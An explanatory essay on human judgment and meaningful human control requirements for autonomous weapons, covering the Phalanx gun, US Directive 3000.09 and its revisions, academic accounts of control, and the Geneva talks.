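# Human Judgment Requirements for Autonomous Systems in High-Consequence Domains

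## What is a human judgment requirement, and why attach one to a narrow autonomous system?

A human judgment requirement is a rule that permits a machine to operate only if a person exercises judgment at specified points. Governments and campaign groups propose such rules mainly for high-consequence domains, where one wrong action can kill people or do irreversible damage. Weapons are the main case. The US Department of Defense has had a directive on autonomy in weapons since 2012. Many states and campaigners want an international standard of "meaningful human control" over the use of force. In 2024, the United States and China made a statement about human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

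These rules can apply to machines that are not intelligent in any broad sense. Some of these machines are decades old, and one of the oldest is a good example for introducing the vocabulary.

### A gun that fires by itself

Many American warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that shoots at anti-ship missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. It first went to sea in 1980. The U.S. Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021) lists what the gun can do on its own: search, detect an object, evaluate whether it is a threat, track it, fire, and check whether the object has been destroyed. Against missiles it fires 4,500 rounds a minute, which empties its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds.

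The Phalanx is a narrow system because it does only one kind of task, however well. Later versions can also hit small fast boats, helicopters and drones, but they are still narrow. The gun also has plenty of autonomy, which is the ability to carry out a task, once started, without further human action. Narrowness and autonomy are independent. A chatbot that only answers questions, for example, is very broad but has almost no autonomy.

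The crew's role depends on the gun's mode. In manual mode, the gun's computer identifies a threat and displays a recommendation to fire, but an operator must fire the gun. This is called having a human in the loop, which means the system waits for a person's approval before each action. In automatic mode, the gun opens fire by itself, and an operator can break off the engagement. This is called having a human on the loop, which means the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. If nobody is at the console, or the console has lost its connection to the gun, the human is out of the loop. The same gun could operate in all three ways in one afternoon, so the terms describe how people operate a machine rather than the machine itself.

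United States policy instead defines a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) pointed out that this definition includes weapons under human supervision as well as weapons without it. A Phalanx in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon even when a sailor is watching every track. There is still no agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to Tan (2026) in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

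Weapons that attack without human approval or supervision may already be in use. Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* reports a Ukrainian developer's claim that drones found and attacked Russian soldiers on their own after losing their communications link. It also reports that a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 apparently had no antenna for contact with an operator. Neither case is certain, because the developer has a product to promote and Ukrainian commanders inferred the Russian drone's autonomy from its wreckage.

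### What a limit on general AI leaves out

Many proposals to restrict AI are based on what a system can do. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent companies from building systems that combine high autonomy, high generality (a wide range of tasks) and high intelligence (skill at cognitive tasks). Anyone who built or ran such a system would face strict liability, which means paying for the harm it caused even if nobody could prove fault. Executives could face criminal penalties in the worst cases. A developer whose system lacks one of these properties could claim a "safe harbor" and face only ordinary liability, where the injured party has to prove fault.

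Aguirre's example of a narrow autonomous system is a self-driving car, which would stay under existing regulation with no enhanced liability. A narrow autonomous weapon could pass the same test because it lacks generality, even though it is autonomous and may be better at its task than any human expert. His caps on computing power would probably not restrict it either, because narrow systems tend to need little. He notes that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4. The Phalanx may not count as AI for Aguirre, who reserves the word for systems that learn from data. A successor that learned to recognise targets from images would count, and could still qualify for the safe harbor.

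Aguirre never states that a narrow autonomous weapon may operate only under human judgment, though he comes close in several places. Under his proposed tiers of regulation, a system that is strong in two of the three properties needs registration, independent audits and a safety case (a documented argument that the risk of major harm stays below a set level). In a footnote, he suggests that an expert virology AI should probably go in a higher tier "even if narrow and passive", because of what people could do with it. He leaves the automation of life-and-death decisions to existing law, suitably extended, and writes that any AI in weaponry must be trustworthy and secure, which he thinks current AI is not.

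He also discusses meaningful human control, though in the tools he would like to see in place of general AI. He argues that people should be centrally involved in what such a tool does, and that to the extent it acts autonomously, it should come with a guarantee that limits its scope of action, ideally a failure probability and a reason to believe it. Such a guarantee would be useful for a naval gun. But it is a finding about the machine, made before anyone uses it, and it could be sound without any person judging whether to fire on a particular day.

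The footnote on virology points to the better fix. Generality is a reasonable concern if the fear is that a system will escape human control altogether, since a gun that can only shoot at incoming objects isn't going to take over anything. But we can infer very little from it about how much harm a single action can do, and the same gun could shoot down an airliner. A human judgment requirement addresses this by applying to the field of use. If a wrong action in that field can kill, a person has to judge, whether the system is narrow or general. The requirement is also milder than the ban on fully autonomous weapons that the advocacy group Human Rights Watch (2012) urged governments to adopt before anyone built them.

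Some civilian rules already work this way. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the United States Department of Homeland Security requires human oversight when its use of AI is "high-impact". A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on, among other things, health and safety, civil rights or critical infrastructure, regardless of how general the system is. A weakness of such rules is that someone has to list the dangerous fields, and someone can usually make exceptions. Under the same policy, the department's chief AI officer can waive any of the requirements, so long as the exception is consistent with law and government-wide policy.

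### Four purposes

People want a human to make the judgment for at least four different reasons: to obey the law, to make sure a moral agent is behind any killing, to have someone to hold responsible, and to catch the machine's errors. These aims are easy to confuse, and a crew could achieve one while failing at another. Suppose a Phalanx in automatic mode is tracking a helicopter that is coming in fast and low, with people aboard and no answer on the radio.

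The duties in international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, to spare civilians and limit incidental harm fall on people. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) reprints, with notes, the American directive requiring anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The captain must do most of this work before the helicopter appears, by establishing what the gun treats as a threat, what civilian traffic is nearby, and whether the gun would distinguish between them. If the answers are good enough, the captain may be able to switch to automatic mode lawfully without looking at individual targets. That judgment holds only while conditions stay roughly as the captain assumed, so the captain must make a new one if the ship sails into the approach path of a civilian airport.

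Another reason to require human judgment is to ensure that a moral agent makes the decision to kill. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) says that autonomous weapons would make life-and-death determinations, "a power previously reserved for humans". If the objection is to a machine deciding who dies, the captain's decision that morning looks too general, because nobody has considered the people in this helicopter. Someone would have to understand that these people are about to die and choose to kill them, while free to choose otherwise. One can reply that an artillery officer who shells a hillside has not considered each soldier on it either, and we still think the officer made the choice. The dispute is therefore partly about how specific a moral decision has to be. The question hardly comes up when the target is a missile with nobody aboard,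 which is one reason the Phalanx has attracted less alarm than weapons that target people.

Human judgment requirements also matter for responsibility. Human Rights Watch's *Reviewing the Record* (2019), a catalogue of the group's publications, describes significant hurdles in both criminal and civil law to holding anyone accountable for what a fully autonomous weapon does. In 2012 the group worried that these obstacles would weaken the law's power to deter future violations. To address that concern, the navy needs someone who had the authority to switch the gun to automatic, understood what it would do, and could have left it off. That person doesn't need fast reactions or a view of the helicopter. A good record of who activated the gun and what they knew at the time would meet most of this need. The danger is that the easiest person to blame is the sailor at the console, who may have had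 only a few seconds and no information except the gun's own.

Now suppose the helicopter belongs to the ship and its transponder has failed. Even if the activation was lawful and the chain of responsibility is clear, the crew will be saved only if someone notices the mistake and stops the gun. That person needs evidence that doesn't come from the gun's radar, enough time to weigh it, and a switch that works. *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer RTX, describes control stations on the current version that let operators visually track and identify targets before the gun engages them. A camera can supply the independent evidence, but it helps only if the operator looks at it and resists automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice over other available evidence. Unlike the other three purposes, catching errors depends on how well operators perform. If they turned out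 to stop more correct shots than mistaken ones, this purpose would become a reason to take them out of the loop, although the case for a moral agent would still stand.

### Where a person can judge, and when it counts

A person's judgment can enter at five points in the life of such a weapon:

1. Design. Engineers, and the officials who set their requirements, fix what the gun will treat as a threat and what the operator will be able to see.
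2. Approval for service. Officials study the test results and decide whether the navy may use the gun, against which targets and in what conditions.
3. Activation. The captain switches it to automatic in a particular place for a particular time.
4. Each action. An operator approves or refuses every engagement, as in manual mode.
5. Abort. An operator breaks off an engagement that has begun, or shuts the gun down.

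People later on the list know more about the particular situation but have less time to think. The designers have years but know nothing about this helicopter, while the operator with a hand on the override knows it is there but has almost no time. Early judgment serves the purposes of law and responsibility fairly well, but people mostly have to rely on the last two points to catch a particular mistake.

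Having plenty of time at the design stage doesn't mean that people use it well. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in an operational environment. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the department's own tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment. By February, the Pentagon had filled three of the ten authorised posts in the group that helps teach these guidelines. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, some were at an early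 stage, and the tenets come from a memo and are not binding. Still, anyone who defends automatic mode by arguing that the careful thinking happened during design needs evidence that it did.

Human control is nominal when a person has a place in the procedure but makes no difference to what the system does. Someone who approves every shot because every shot is correct still has real control if they would have stopped a wrong one. In 2012, Human Rights Watch similarly counted some weapons with a human on the loop as "effectively out-of-the-loop" because the supervision was so limited. Aguirre expects the same to happen to executives and commanders whose AI advisers repeatedly give good advice, and wonders when their role will shrink to clicking "yes, go ahead".

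People can also have real control over one part of a system's operation and only nominal control over another. A captain who understands the gun and decides to switch it on has real control over whether it operates in those waters, and can fairly be held responsible for that. But if the operator's screen shows only the gun's own classification of the helicopter, nobody on board has real control over whether that classification is right.

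## What does United States policy mean by "appropriate levels of human judgment"?

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 is the main American rule on autonomy in weapons. It applies, for example, when a captain switches a naval gun to automatic mode. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The department replaced it with a revised version in January 2023 and is now under orders to revise it again. The directive is an internal policy that binds the whole department, including the armed services, but the department's leaders can rewrite it or waive parts of it without asking Congress.

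### The policy sentence

The central rule in the Department of Defense's current directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This rule requires weapons to be designed so that people can exercise judgment, but it doesn't require anyone to do so. Other provisions partly address this. The armed services must certify that they have trained operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgment, and commanders must use each weapon in a way that matches its design, testing and approval.

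The sentence mentions both commanders and operators, so the judgment can come from an officer who chose the place and time but never saw the target. The sentence does not specify how much judgment is enough or when it must be exercised.

### Who selects the target

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets. Some autonomous weapons, such as the Phalanx in automatic mode, are called operator-supervised because they are designed to let operators end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

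The Department of Defense allows a semi-autonomous weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, bring them to the operator's attention, rank the selected ones, time the shot and guide the munition to the target, as long as the operator decides which targets to engage. The definition doesn't set how long the operator must look at a target or require any evidence besides the machine's. A weapon therefore still counts as semi-autonomous if its operator accepts every suggestion within two seconds, while the Phalanx is in the more autonomous category even if the ship's captain has spent all morning studying the local air traffic.

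The operator's choice also has to be specific. An operator can select a whole group at once, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a type of target doesn't count as a group. If the order is to destroy any tank of a certain model, the weapon selects the targets and is therefore autonomous.

### Testing

An officer who makes the decision in advance relies on a prediction of what the weapon will do, so much of the directive aims to make that prediction reliable. The Department of Defense requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Its controls must show trained operators which actions are theirs and which are the machine's, and give them a clear procedure for switching functions on and off.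 After a software change, testers must check that the critical safety features work as well as before.

The directive sets no numerical threshold for any of these duties. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, so officials have to decide what is acceptable as well as what is appropriate. It adds that minimising failures does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never firing, which is sensible because a gun that never fires cannot stop missiles.

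### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Three senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before formal development, which starts after the preliminary design work, and again before fielding, which makes the weapon available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. Early research and experiments do not need this approval.

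At the first review, which covers designs and plans, the officials must verify that the design would allow appropriate human judgment in the military's expected use of the weapon, that its logic for choosing targets accounts for risks to everything that isn't a target, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. At the second review, the Department of Defense requires a demonstration that the weapon, its controls, its doctrine and its training together allow people to exercise that judgment. Testing must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

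Four kinds of weapon are exempt from both reviews:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with personnel, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number. They may select only "materiel" as targets.
3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that select materiel targets in defence of remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels.
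4. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, such as jamming.

An exempt weapon must still meet the policy's requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment, meet the testing requirements and pass a legal review. Department guidance must also require programmes to document the reason for the exemption before development and again before fielding.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the officials who conduct it. The directive doesn't define urgent need or set an expiration date for waivers. A waiver removes only the review. The weapon must still allow appropriate levels of human judgment, but the three officials no longer have to confirm that it does.

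It is hard to know how strict the review is in practice. DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through it, were going through it or would have to. Reviewers must also check that weapons using AI are consistent with the department's Responsible AI strategy. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office found 29 of the strategy's 64 planned efforts incomplete as of April 2026. Reviewers can still check a weapon against the other 35, but some of the tools they were supposed to have may not exist.

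### Three weapons under the rules

A crew might fire an anti-ship missile at an enemy frigate beyond the horizon. The missile flies most of the way by itself, then switches on its seeker and homes in on what it finds. The Department of Defense counts such "fire and forget" weapons as semi-autonomous, so they need no senior review, provided that the crew's tactics maximise the probability that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. A person has judged which ship to attack, and that judgment must remain sound throughout the flight.

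If a ferry strays into view and the missile hits it, that is an unintended engagement, but it doesn't make the missile autonomous, because the category depends on how the military intends to use the weapon. If the crew instead fired the same missile into a strait to sink any warship of a certain class, that use would need senior approval, because a class is too general to count as the operator's selection.

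A gun that protects an air base from rockets and drones is autonomous if it opens fire by itself. It can still qualify for the second exemption if an operator supervises it, the base has personnel, and it is there to intercept time-critical or saturation attacks. Nobody has to approve individual shots. People exercise judgment when they decide what the gun will treat as a threat, when to turn it on, and, if the operator can stop it, whether to do so.

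The gun would lose the exemption if the military used it against people climbing the fence, since people aren't materiel. The directive leaves the definition of "materiel" to the department's dictionary of military terms. In the ordinary sense of military equipment, a helicopter qualifies even with a crew inside. The military therefore needs a senior review before aiming such a gun at people, but an exempt gun could still kill people.

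A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose a commander sends one over a stretch of desert for an hour to destroy any mobile missile launcher it finds. The munition is autonomous because nobody has selected a particular launcher. It is attacking rather than defending, so no exemption applies and it needs both reviews. The officials would have to be satisfied, for instance, that it stops when the hour is up and that its method of recognising launchers accounts for the risk of mistaking fuel trucks for them.

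If the officials approve, the munition can destroy a launcher and kill its crew without anyone having looked at them. Human judgment over that strike consists of the commander's choice of area, time and type of target, plus everything designers and reviewers did earlier. The military would need a new approval to use the munition in a city or change its algorithms if the difference was substantial enough to fall outside what the officials had approved. Adding a mode in which an operator picks every target wouldn't avoid the review, because weapons that can also select targets on their own still need it.

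### What the directive leaves out

The directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities, even fully autonomous ones. A program that chose its own targets on an enemy's power network wouldn't need approval under the directive, although the law of war would still apply. The directive also excludes mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed vehicles and any system that isn't a weapon.

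The last exclusion may matter most, because decision-support systems usually fall under it. Software that recommends targets can influence who dies more than the missile does, though the missile is more easily recognized as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that excluding such software is a mistake on the directive's own terms, because the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what a system can do without an operator, whatever it is made of. Bondar and Mande think software should count as a weapon if it can fuse sensor data, assign targets and decide when to strike. They propose a definition that covers any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, including software that directs other weapons.

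Their proposal would close a gap, since a network of individually simple drones could otherwise escape review as a whole. But it wouldn't cover software that only recommends strikes. If a person approves each strike, the system doesn't engage targets without further human intervention, so it falls outside the proposed definition even if the person approves every recommendation. A rule for that case would have to address the quality of the approvals.

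### Is a human always in the loop?

Officials often describe American policy as if it required a human in the loop. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Defense Department official's statement that, under the directive, the person operating an autonomous system "has always been in the loop". *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, quotes a similar statement that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions".

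The directive does not require a human "in the loop," and the phrase doesn't appear in it. It defines a category of weapons that engage targets without further intervention by an operator and sets out how officials can approve them. An automatic gun that fires unless a sailor stops it has a human "on the loop," and it doesn't need the senior review.

Read charitably, the officials may be describing current practice, which can be stricter than the rule, or using "in the loop" to mean that somebody in the chain of command decided to use the weapon and is responsible for it. The second meaning probably fits nearly every weapon, and it fits landmines. But someone who hears the assurance will reasonably picture a person approving each strike, which the directive doesn't require. Current practice could also change without breaching the directive. In its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026,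 the Pentagon anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them.

### The dispute over "appropriate"

The United States has defended its flexible wording at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, notably in a 2018 working paper on human-machine interaction. The paper argued that the right level of human judgment varies by weapon, by kind of warfare, and even by function within one weapon. Machines perform some functions better than people do. For example, a defensive gun can hit an incoming missile with a speed and accuracy no human gunner could match. On this argument, a weapon should be judged by whether it carries out the intentions of the people using it.

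The paper also distinguished judgment from control. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever the machine recommends may have full control of the weapon while exercising hardly any judgment. On this view, operators could comply with a rule requiring a button-press before every shot without giving much thought to each one.

These are good arguments against requiring a person to approve every shot. If the base-defence gun had to wait for approval, rockets would often land before it fired. But the arguments establish only that the right level of judgment varies, and a standard can vary and still be definite. Speed limits, for example, differ from road to road but are posted on signs. The directive doesn't specify which level of judgment applies in which situation. Its glossary defines "fielding", "operating state" and "operator", but not "appropriate levels of human judgment".

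Human Rights Watch objects to this lack of a definition. It accepted that the new directive showed the department was serious about having policies and processes for these weapons, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security concerns the weapons raise (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The group wants meaningful human control instead, although "meaningful" also needs to be defined.

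A defender of the directive could reply that law is full of open terms, such as "reasonable care", and that people manage to apply them because courts decide cases and publish their reasons. Over time, everyone gets a fair idea of what counts as careless. The senior review could do the same for "appropriate". Three officials have to decide whether a particular design allows enough judgment, and a record of their decisions would gradually show what the word means. Since the Pentagon won't discuss which weapons it has reviewed, the word may have acquired a fairly precise meaning within the department while remaining vague to outsiders. The vagueness is therefore a smaller problem for the department's engineers than for legislators, allies or anyone else trying to tell whether the department has followed its own rule. The same problem may soon arise in legislation, since a Senate defence bill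 would require appropriate levels of human judgment in planning attacks without, as NOTUS notes, detailing what that judgment would look like.

### What changed in 2023

The 2023 revision kept the policy sentence. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called the new version "not a major policy change." Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also found that the update clarified policy more than it altered it. Human Rights Watch agreed that the new text didn't radically change the old one, but criticized it for that.

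Both versions require the two reviews, as Horowitz told Breaking Defense, and neither prohibits any particular weapon. In 2012, the department defined an autonomous weapon as one that needs no further intervention "by a human operator", according to the text the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time. The 2023 definition shortens this to "an operator", but the change matters little because the newer glossary defines an operator as a person.

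Other changes had more substance. The department wrote its AI ethics principles into the directive, including one that AI capabilities must be "governable", meaning that people can disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It clarified each office's role and set up a working group to support the senior reviewers and advise the services on whether a weapon needs review. It also added the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. The older exemption for defensive weapons covered only crewed platforms and installations, so its use was tied to protecting people. The new one covers, for example, a supervised gun that fires by itself to protect an empty boat.

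*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that an official explained the revised directive's attention to AI by saying that AI would probably play an increasing role in a range of systems, though not in every autonomous weapon. The Arms Control Association, an advocacy group, read the revision as an attempt to make deployment easier by clarifying the approval process. That reading is compatible with Horowitz's account, because a developer who knows what reviewers will ask for can get approval faster even if the requirements have not changed.

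### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered another revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense, whom it calls the Secretary of War, 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and it requires the department to review the directive every year after that. The order followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

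The memorandum does not instruct anyone to keep, strengthen or drop "appropriate levels of human judgment". It requires the update to respect the chain of command and to fit a general policy of adopting AI faster and removing unnecessary barriers. The same policy requires AI systems to be controllable, which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This is closer to having a human on the loop than in the loop. A commander could meet that definition by noticing after an attack that a weapon had selected a poor target and adjusting the weapon before the next attack. That would be useful, but it wouldn't be a judgment about the first attack.

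Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that he feared the department would move too fast, and that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war. Horowitz was less worried about the rewrite because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. He may be right, but reliability is separate from judgment. A loitering munition that always destroyed the intended type of vehicle would be very reliable, but somebody would still have to decide whether to use it at a particular time and place. Horowitz also suggested that Congress could put the central role of the human into law.

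By 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, neither a new version of the directive nor a report explaining a delay had appeared in public. The 2023 text is therefore the latest wording on judgment available to assess. The Pentagon may have signed a replacement without releasing it. It released the 2023 directive to the public, but it approved the April 2026 targeting doctrine without disclosing it.

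Meanwhile, the department is planning an organisation that would use these weapons on a large scale. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial operating capability, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A new unified combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress grants it and the 2023 directive still applies, the new commander, like every other combatant commander, will have to ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon in a way that exceeds its exemption without the senior officials' approval.

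## What makes human control meaningful, and how much of it have states agreed on?

The main rival to the American standard is "meaningful human control", a phrase from Article 36, a small British disarmament group. In April 2013 the group published a critique of British policy on autonomous weapons. The government had promised that its weapons would always be under human control, and Article 36 replied that the promise was of little value until ministers explained what kind of control they meant. The group wanted meaningful human control over individual attacks.

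The group began with two judgments that it expected most people to share. The first was that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. The second was that a person who presses a fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not have adequate control. Acceptable control must therefore involve more than pressing the button, and the group used "meaningful" to refer to whatever else was required. This vagueness helped the phrase spread, because governments and writers with quite different ideas of control could all adopt it.

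Two imaginary cases show the differences. In the first, a machine proposes strikes on a screen, and an operator approves all of them, with about two seconds for each and no time to look. In the second, a commander wants to sink an enemy warship. Patrol aircraft have searched a square of open sea and found only that warship. The commander launches a weapon that will attack any warship it finds in that square during the next forty minutes. It has no radio link, so nobody can watch it or call it back.

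A rule that required only a human in the loop would allow the first and forbid the second, a result that almost no one who has tried to define meaningful control has wanted.

### Informed decisions

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre offered one of the first detailed definitions in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Both men have also worked on the American directive, Scharre as leader of the group that drafted the 2012 version. They proposed three conditions:

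1. People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the armed forces have trained its operators, so that people can control its use effectively.

The hurried operator fails the first two conditions because the approvals, though perhaps conscious, aren't informed, and the operator can't tell whether any particular strike is lawful. The commander meets all three if the weapon is well tested, since the aircraft have supplied the information and none of the conditions requires anyone to supervise the weapon after launch.

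Horowitz and Scharre checked proposed definitions of meaningful human control against weapons that armies already use, and thought a definition was probably wrong if it ruled out weapons that nobody objects to. A stricter proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, would have required a commander to have full awareness of the target area. People have long attacked targets they can't see, so that standard would rule out much more than autonomous weapons.

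Existing practice is a useful but limited check, because if some accepted weapons already give people too little control, using them as the baseline means accepting the same defect in new ones. The second condition also doesn't specify how recent the information must be. The commander knew what was in the square at launch. If the weapon had searched for eight hours instead of forty minutes, the commander's decision would have been just as conscious and the weapon just as well tested, but by the end that knowledge would have been of little use.

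### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza argue that people control their actions when those actions come from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. For example, a driver on an empty road is in control of the car partly because she would brake if a child ran out, even if none ever does.

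Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for machines. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that what the system does be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what it can do and recognises that others may fairly hold them responsible for what it does. By "system" they mean the people and organisations involved as well as the device.

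These conditions make the hurried operator almost irrelevant. If the machine proposes only fighters as targets, and would stop proposing a man who dropped his rifle and raised his hands, the arrangement tracks the right reasons and the operator's click adds nothing. If the machine proposes a man with a shovel as readily as a man with a rifle, tracking fails and the click doesn't fix it. The operator, who doesn't know how the machine chooses, doesn't meet the tracing condition, but the officer who studied the machine's test results and set the two-second pace may meet it.

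The warship case is harder than it looks because the system tracks some reasons but not others. If the aircraft had spotted a ferry in the square, the commander wouldn't have launched, so until launch the system responds to the presence of civilians. After launch, it responds only to what its sensors can detect. If the warship's crew surrendered in the twentieth minute, the weapon would sink the ship anyway. Whether this partial tracking is good enough depends on how likely such changes are and how much they matter, and the theory doesn't set a threshold for either.

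The account's main practical weakness is that engineers can't directly measure whether a weapon "responds to the relevant moral reasons", as they can measure how often it mistakes a ferry for a frigate. The designer's and the commander's reasons may also differ from each other and from those the law recognizes. But the account explains something that Horowitz and Scharre leave out. If two commanders are equally well informed at launch, the one whose weapon would break off its attack if the facts changed has more control.

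### Limits on the weapon and its surroundings

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the law of armed conflict, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute tried to give military planners more concrete guidance. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), by Vincent Boulanin and colleagues, describes three ways people can exercise control. They can limit the weapon itself by restricting its types of target, operating time and area of operation, or by adding a fail-safe. They can control the environment by using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or by keeping civilians out with barriers and warnings. They can also supervise the weapon and intervene when necessary.

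The right combination depends on the situation, and strong measures of one kind can partly make up for weak measures of another. The commander has no supervision, but restricting the weapon to one target type, one square, forty minutes and empty water provides a lot of the control. The operator reviews every strike but has only two seconds, which is too short to supervise anything, so any real control has to come from limits on where the machine looks and what it may propose.

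The commander's launch can therefore be acceptable under all three accounts, though the objections that could arise differ. Horowitz and Scharre would worry about poor reconnaissance, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven about what the weapon ignores once it is in the air. Boulanin and colleagues would be the first to object to the eight-hour version, because they want people to limit duration, among other things. The accounts differ more on the hurried operator. Horowitz and Scharre would reject that case outright. Under the other two accounts, the operator's approval is worthless, but somebody else may still have adequate control over the strikes.

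### Control that belongs to an organisation

That possibility underlies an objection by Merel Ekelhof, who researched how armed forces choose targets. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she argued that the debate concentrates on one operator and one weapon at the moment of attack, which isn't how a modern military exercises control. In a planned air campaign, commanders set objectives, analysts develop targets, specialists match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians, lawyers advise, and a commander approves the list before a pilot takes off. The pilot may drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud onto coordinates that other people supplied, without ever seeing the target.

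If meaningful control requires the person who releases the weapon to have looked at the target, neither the pilot nor most crews on such missions have it. Ekelhof argues that control is spread across the organisation, and that we have to examine the whole process to see whether there is enough of it.

She is right about the pilot, and her argument also changes the case of the hurried operator. Two seconds may be plenty if a team of analysts spent a week on each target and the operator only releases the weapons, but the same click after two seconds is far too hurried if the machine generated the targets that morning and the operator is the first person to see them.

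But an organisation can also divide control in a way that leaves nobody with it. Analysts may let a doubtful target through because a commander will check it, while the commander approves it because the analysts already have. The pilot case works because we can name people who examined the target and had the power to remove it from the list. Anyone who relies on distributed control ought to be able to name such people and show that they had the time and information to use that power. Tracing is a weaker requirement, since it requires one person who understands the system but doesn't require anyone to have examined the particular target.

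### The Geneva compromise

Governments have argued over these questions in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons its parties consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so one objection can block a new measure, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties decided in 2016 to set up a Group of Governmental Experts on these weapons. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting the parts of an agreement without deciding whether it would be a treaty or something weaker.

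The compromise phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft as of 18 December, states that this is "needed to ensure the use and effects" of the weapons comply with international law. The phrase combines the American term, "judgment", with the campaigners' term, "control". It omits "meaningful" and includes "context-appropriate", a concession to the American view that the right amount varies.

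The term doesn't specify when the judgment has to happen. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked states whether it meant that people could exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects and engages a target.

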